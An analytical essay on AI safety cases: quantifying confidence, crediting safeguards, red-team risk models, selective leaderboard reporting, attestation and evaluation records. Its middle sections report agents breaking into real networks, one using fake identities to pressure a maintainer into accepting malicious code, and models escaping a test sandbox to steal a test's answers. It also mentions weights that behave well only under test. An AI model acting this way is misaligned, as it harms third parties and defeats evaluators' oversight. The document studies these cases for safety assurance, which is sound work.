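One worked example covers a small fragment of a safety case, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days: one for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for switching the model off. The fragment needs seven probabilities, which cover the evidence for each step and the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. Multiplying illustrative values between 60% and 90% gives an overall confidence of about 17%. A more cautious method adds up the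 doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts add up to more than 100%, so the confidence is zero. Reaching 95% for the fragment would require each of the seven probabilities to be about 99.3%, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

These figures are low partly because of the method. Barrett and colleagues note that each additional uncertain claim lowers the total, so a developer who argues more thoroughly can end up with a lower calculated confidence.

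Some of the inputs were forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts, so they ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 expert roles. The copies gave probabilities over up to five rounds, with a summary of the panel's answers after each. On 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The panel then assessed eight objections to the template by Goemans and colleagues and rated seven 62% to 73% likely to hold. Two of those seven concern hidden configurations. One is that attackers' own datasets would undermine the evaluation (73%), and the other is that developers have limited knowledge of later enhancements to a model (62%).

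These estimates deserve little weight. They varied by only a few points between runs, but 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus, and forecasts near 50% can be well calibrated while giving little information about any particular question.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument and deciding which doubts to investigate first, but not as an absolute measure of confidence. Safety engineers seem even more sceptical. In interviews the study cites, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

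Bloomfield and Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts as a general rule. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they choose the formula according to how the claims relate to one another. They still multiply in the seven-day example, because each step there depends on the one before. For claims about separate hazards or operating conditions, they use a weighted average. In their example, three groups of hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and the assessor's confidence about them is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, which gives an average of 90.5%.

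The assessor then multiplies this by their confidence that the list is complete and has no overlaps. With 99% confidence, the result is 89.6%. For a model with hidden configurations, this confidence could easily matter most. An evaluator who was only 70% sure of having listed every configuration would end up with about 63%, and better evidence on the listed ones could not raise the result above 70%.

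The choice of formula can also affect the result more than the evidence does. Bloomfield and Rushby combine three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% in several ways and get results from 55% to 99.7%. Two assessors who used different formulas could therefore agree on every input and still disagree about whether to release the model.

Bloomfield and Rushby still see a use for numbers, because verbal estimates can also be misleading. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, American decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty, while engineers had serious concerns they had not quantified.

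### What worst-case reasoning leaves out

A strong argument for averaging is that comparing models only by their most dangerous configurations can favor the model with more expected deaths. Suppose model A's most dangerous configuration would kill 10,000 people, and the chance that anyone runs it in a given year is one in a million. Model B's would kill 50 people, and the yearly chance that someone runs it is one in ten. A's worst case is 200 times as deadly as B's, but A's expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year and B's is 5. Choosing B for its milder worst case therefore means accepting 500 times as many expected deaths. The average still includes all 10,000 deaths from A's worst case, weighted by their probability.

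Averaging also draws attention to ordinary harms. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby urge companies and governments to consider representative risks as well as the worst ones, because a minor risk can become intolerable when a widely used system repeats it many times. If the pharmacy's model answered 100 million questions a year, it would give 295,000 wrong answers about doses. A developer who tested only whether the model helps with weapons would miss these errors.

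The reply depends on honest weights, which must include the assessor's doubt about the analysis itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysis behind "one in a million" is worthless, perhaps because an attacker has a way in that nobody considered. If the assessor assumes the worst in that case, as in the bound above, A's expected toll rises from 0.01 deaths to about 100. The same doubt about B raises its toll only from 5 to about 5.5, so averaging now favors B. To prefer A, the developer would have to reduce the doubt to about 0.05%, which is more confidence than experts can usually justify.

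It may be easier to remove the dangerous configuration. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. By design, the core does not contain enough fissile material for such an explosion, which is a much stronger argument than a calculation that one is very unlikely.

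## Crediting the most favourable configuration

A reactor's designers can leave a bomb-like explosion out of their calculations because they choose the fuel and inspectors can check it. A model's developer also controls part of the configuration, such as the classifiers that screen answers, and may want to assess risk with them running. The developer takes best-case credit if it then applies the result to everything it sells, whether or not the classifiers are running.

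Sometimes the test itself is the only support for that step. A developer implicitly assumes that customers' prompts and fine-tuning make no difference whenever it concludes "the model is safe" from "the model refused in our tests" without stating which settings the tests used and who can change them. Hardly anyone would openly make that assumption without evidence.

A developer can instead justify the credit by showing that people actually get the favourable setting. The mixed rule allows for this. If nobody can run the model without its safeguards, the worst case also excludes the unprotected model, so worst-case reasoning is compatible with the credit, but only when the developer has supported it.

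There is a good argument for allowing earned credit. An engineer who certifies a lift assumes that it has brakes, because someone inspects them, and passengers would learn little from a certificate that ignored the brakes. Similarly, the risk from a model without safeguards is a poor guide to the risk from a product that always runs with them. Developers would also have less reason to improve their safeguards if they got no credit for them.

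### What the developer has to show

To earn the credit, a developer needs evidence that it meets four conditions.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer specifies the setting | A list of the model version, system prompt, safeguards and tools that the claim covers | The claim mentions "safeguards" but not which ones |
| Users and intruders can't change it | Access controls, attempts by testers to switch the setting off, protection of the weights | A partner's account runs without safeguards |
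| The tests and the product use the same setting | Matching records, or proof that the product is better protected than the tested version | The developer tested an earlier snapshot |
| The developer retests after changes | Dated results and a rule on which changes cancel them | Someone loosens a classifier after approval |

These conditions concern whether a safeguard is running, not how well it works. A developer who meets all four can assume that attackers will face the classifier, but still has to measure how often they get past it, because a jailbreak works without switching the classifier off.

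The specification matters most when a company sells one model in several forms. Anthropic did this again in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers can use directly. Evidence about Fable 5.1's stricter safeguards should not be credited to Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic needs a separate argument for Mythos 5.1 customers, perhaps based on how it vets them.

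Even a small gap in enforcement can push the average risk over the limit. In the invented example of four configurations, the risk was 0.1% in the standard setting and 20% with the safeguards off. If those were the only two configurations, the average would stay within the 1% limit only if the safeguards covered at least 95.5% of harmful requests. Anthropic had a gap in enforcement for most of a year, when its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats.

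A provider that changes its product every week can't repeat months of red teaming after each change. It could specify which changes invalidate earlier test results, such as a new model version, and rerun a sample of the tests after smaller changes.

### From red teaming to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could earn this kind of credit. Without safeguards, the paper's hypothetical model would give novices (people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000) real help in causing large-scale harm, so the developer can't make an inability argument. The developer trains the model to refuse, checks customers' identities, screens requests and answers with classifiers, bans repeat offenders, pays people who report jailbreaks and fixes known ones every 24 hours. It has to show that, with these safeguards, the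 product adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the protected model to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. This produces a curve for each red-team member that relates time spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

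Bans would keep interrupting the red team, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. Red-team members keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their totals. To find out how much time to add, the developer has a different team try to get around the identity checks and has experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't use.

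The developer combines the curves and feeds them into a model of attackers' behaviour. Write $a$ for the number of serious attempts per year, $D$ for the harm from a successful one, $f_T(t)$ for the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ for the chance that an attempt succeeds after time $t$. The expected harm per year is

$$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

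The developer calculates $R$ for a world without the product and for a world with it. The difference is the harm the product adds.

Safeguards lower the estimate by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker would make $Q$ useful requests per day to the unprotected model, and needs an extra $E(r)$ days to get $r$ requests past the safeguards. The attacker then reaches the same chance of success later:

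$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

In an invented example, ten people a year make a serious attempt, spending an average of four months each. Without the product, each month of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.04 a year. With the unprotected model, each month adds 0.5 points and the expected number is 0.2. If getting each month's worth of requests past the safeguards takes three extra months, attackers progress at a quarter of the speed and the expected number is 0.05. The protected product therefore adds 0.01 successes a year, compared with 0.16 for the unprotected one.

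The estimate depends heavily on the red team. If real attackers needed only one extra month instead of three, the product would add 0.06 successes a year, six times as many. The paper therefore calls for a red team that is more competent on average than the novices, earns large sums for getting past the safeguards and has no competing incentive, such as shares in the company.

Testing continues after release because more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. The red team searches online for new jailbreak methods, and if the risk estimate is heading past the threshold, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. Using example values, the researchers simulated the sudden release of a jailbreak that worked on every request. The risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still had work to do, so a one-month response was fast enough. A month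 would be too slow for harms that take only a few days, and the paper leaves this problem open.

The imagined developer specifies its safeguards clearly and keeps testing them, but its evidence on the other two conditions is weaker. It fixes jailbreaks in the product every 24 hours, while in the test it also fixes them after every three fulfilled requests. The test safeguards are therefore stricter than the product's, which could make the product look safer than it is. The paper describes the change as cautious because experts judge that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day, so the result depends on that judgement.

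For enforcement, the paper relies on the developer's own commitments and on the view that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. A real developer would need evidence about insiders and about theft of the weights. The researchers describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but a critic can still use it to see which input to dispute and how much the answer would change.

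### The dispute over tests with safeguards off

Evaluators also have to test the model without its safeguards to find out how much protection the safeguards provide. In August 2026, a set of such tests led to a public disagreement about what the results meant.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models as agents in 122 runs, giving them the task of breaking into simulated networks. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused,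 and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

OpenAI (2026) wrote that the reduced-safeguard configurations "did not reflect ordinary deployment". Anthropic said the conditions were "not representative of any of our production models" (quoted in Financial Express, *How Anthropic’s Mythos 5 and OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol deceived cybersecurity tests*), and added that the prompts had placed no specific restrictions on the agents' internet use. AISI described its choices as common practice in frontier evaluations and necessary for measuring a model's maximum capabilities.

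AISI also wrote that the conditions did not reflect how models reach the public, and OpenAI accepts that some evaluators deliberately lower safeguards to measure capability. The two sides still disagree about how much the incident reveals about the products.

The companies are right that the frequency doesn't carry over to customers' agents. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, but all of those runs lacked the public safeguards. The runs were also not independent, because some agents reused accounts and files left by earlier ones. A customer's agent might go out of bounds far less often.

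However, the companies would need more evidence to claim credit for their classifiers. They could repeat the runs in a sealed environment with the classifiers on and count how many of the 19 actions still occurred. OpenAI's statement includes no such comparison. The classifiers were also only one difference. AISI lists other possible causes: a very hard task, prompts that sometimes wrongly implied there was no legitimate solution, and a lack of instructions about internet use. An ordinary customer could give an agent an impossible task, internet access and vague instructions without changing any safeguard.

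Outside researchers also disagree about how to interpret the incident. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who stresses the human decisions behind it: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research puts more weight on the fact that agents from several developers have chosen unauthorised routes, which suggests that the tendency is hard to train away. On Mitchell's reading, the configuration would explain most of what happened, whereas on Hobbhahn's, some of the risk would remain in other configurations. Running the same tasks with clear limits on internet use would help to decide between the two readings.

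AISI responded with tighter network controls, live monitoring and better checks on its tasks. These changes make the tests safer without AISI having to leave the classifiers on. But outside testers also need access to the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give AISI the model before release, although similar US organisations received it. AISI therefore could not check the model's settings before customers had it.

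### Models that run inside companies

A developer's staff often use configurations that the public never gets. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that researchers who evaluate models often work with helpful-only versions. A malicious employee or an intruder in the company's systems could misuse one. The classifiers on the public product would not stop either, so they deserve no credit in a safety case for internal use.

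The danger doesn't require a malicious person. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running without the usual guardrails, had escaped from an isolated test environment. They broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test they were taking. A safety case that covered only the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have been irrelevant to this attack, even though the attack involved the same underlying model.

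A developer can still earn credit for any internal safeguards it has. It could limit who may use a helpful-only model, keep the model in a closed environment and monitor what employees ask it to do. These safeguards must meet the same conditions, including enforcement against intruders. The Hugging Face incident shows that the developer must also test whether the model can get out of the closed environment.

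Outsiders have few ways to check such a case. As Transformer describes the laws, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of internal use, but they can file the reports privately and the law sets no minimum standard for their content. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly identical wording on internal use. From January 2028 Illinois will require auditors to check whether companies follow their safety plans, but not whether the plans are any good.

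### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can also gain credit it hasn't earned by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by scores calculated from these votes.

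The researchers analysed about two million comparisons and found that a few companies had tested many variants privately and could withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. There was also no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one customers could use. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

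Publishing the best of 27 scores exaggerates quality even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each score equals the true value plus normally distributed noise, and measure the noise in standard deviations. The chance that one variant scores below $x$ is $\Phi(x)$, the normal distribution function, so the chance that all 27 do is $\Phi(x)^{27}$. At $x = 1.95$, $\Phi(x)$ is about 0.974 and its 27th power is about a half. Half the time, then, the best score is more than 1.95 standard deviations too high. Its average is

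$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 27\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{26}\,dx \approx 2.0,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The average is slightly above the halfway point because the best score is sometimes far above it but rarely far below.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed both the charge of favouritism and the size of the effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* states that any provider may test several variants, under a policy public since March 2024. A simulation by Singh and colleagues had suggested that private testing could add 100 points to a score. LMArena objected that this figure depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread, and its own simulation gave about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that the researchers mixed luck with real differences between variants, which a leaderboard ought to reveal.

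LMArena's figure fits the arithmetic above. The best of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard deviations too high, so LMArena's 11-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. The best of 27 would then score about 10 points too high. Scores based on fewer votes are noisier. LMArena mentions one score of 1069 with a margin of 27 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 14 points, and the best of 27 such scores would be about 28 points too high.

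New votes reduce the error. LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. But if a variant was chosen on its first 2,000 votes and the score weights all votes equally, about half of the lead it gained by luck will remain when the label is removed. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every result permanently and limit each provider to a few private variants at a time, such as three. Willison complained that an early reply from the site had not addressed the problem of selection, and said that unpublished scores would have shown how well companies were really doing.

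That September, LMArena (2025) published a policy that limits the leaderboard to generally available models. This addresses the worry that a company might rank one version and sell another, but it doesn't remove the luck in choosing which version to release.

Choosing the configuration with the best test result can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tests 27 system prompts on 400 harmful requests each, and the model's true failure rate is 5% with every prompt. The lowest observed rate will be about 3% on average. If the limit is 4%, the developer will probably report a pass even though the true rate exceeds the limit. Retesting the chosen prompt on new requests would correct the error, as it would for an overstated worst case.

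### Checking which model an interface serves

Even an honest test of the right version earns credit only if the product still runs that version. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed statistical tests to check which model an interface serves, and in 2025 Cai and colleagues examined the limits of such tests. These tests require a trusted copy of the model. The evaluator sends the same prompts many times to the copy and to the interface, then calculates whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model and settings.

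Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" to some question 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 50% of the time. With about 385 answers from each source, the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the provider diverts only a tenth of requests to the substitute, the difference shrinks from ten percentage points to one, and the evaluator needs about 38,000 answers from each source. Using many prompts can reduce these numbers, but small diversions remain much harder to detect.

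Such a test can reveal that a provider has replaced the model for everyone or changed a setting that affects ordinary answers. It will probably miss a change that affects only certain customers or topics, such as the silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5, unless the evaluator uses an affected account or prompt. A provider that recognised the evaluator could also give it the approved model while giving everyone else a different one.

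For a closed model, usually only the developer has a trusted copy. An outside evaluator can save answers from the approved version and compare them with later ones. This can reveal a change since approval, but not whether the approved version was what the developer claimed.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation gives more direct evidence of what is running. A suitable processor computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software and data loaded into a protected area, then signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone can compare the signed fingerprint with that of the tested version. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights.

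This can rule out a silent change of model version, and silent changes to the system prompt and classifiers if the protected area also contains them. It doesn't cover anything outside that area, so another server could still rewrite a request on its way in or send some customers to a different machine. To rule that out, the provider would have to attach proof to every answer, covering the request exactly as the customer sent it.

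Outsiders also have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. Attestation can't reveal a trigger that training has left in the weights. The weights have the same fingerprint during the test and in use, so the proof would be valid even if the model behaved well only when it recognised a test.

### Records that tie a result to a configuration

Evaluators sometimes don't know which configuration they tested. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told models they had no internet access when a set-up mistake had given them access. A fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. A report that described this test as offline would have been wrong, even though nobody meant to hide anything.

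A commentary in SC Media proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run. The record would cover the version of the test software, the model and its safeguards, the permitted targets and the network access actually in force. If someone later found a fault in a shared test environment, customers could ask whether their own runs had used that environment. This goes further than Anthropic's advice to document test configurations, because it would entitle customers to an answer.

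Good records show what the evaluator tested, unless the evaluator falsified them. They don't show what the provider is running today or reveal a state inside the model, although later researchers can look for signs of such a state in saved outputs.

Many evaluators don't keep enough evidence for their past claims to be reconstructed. In their August 2026 census of Inspect Evals, Qin and Tong gave a reason for each of the 110 evaluations whose past claims they couldn't reconstruct. Seven of these came from a separate random sample. Of the other 103, 47 had evidence that wasn't tied firmly enough to the original claim, 35 lacked results needed for a comparison, and nine lacked records of the judges' decisions. The remaining 12 had other problems, such as an unclear target.

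In many of these cases the code for running the test was still available. Qin and Tong point out that a new run would not have solved the problem, because it produces new evidence and can't recover what happened in the original run. For a safety case, the developer therefore has to save the evidence at the time of the test. If the provider later changes the model or a safeguard, it may be impossible to recreate the configuration that received the credit.

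### System specifications

An evaluator who can identify the running configuration still needs to know which one the provider promised. Several developers publish a model specification, which describes how they intend their model to behave. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that these documents leave a gap because they set targets for training, but the provider can change the model's behaviour after training. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which is one such document, the model should be open about any way in which it is failing to help. The original safeguard in Fable 5 would have silently reduced the quality of answers without changing that training target.

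Forethought proposes that companies either apply their model specifications to every deployment or publish a "system spec" for the whole product, including whatever surrounds the model. It also wants them to pledge to disclose any intervention that alters answers only under certain conditions, and to do so prominently rather than deep inside a long technical document. Employees who discovered a breach of this pledge would then have a clear reason to report it.

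A specification makes clear what the provider has promised, so a hidden change is harder to explain away as normal practice. It does not stop a provider from secretly breaking its promise. Forethought calls the protection such pledges offer "rather weak" and expects third-party verification to replace them eventually. Verification would still need something like a specification, because a signed fingerprint is useful only if the provider has stated which configuration it should match.
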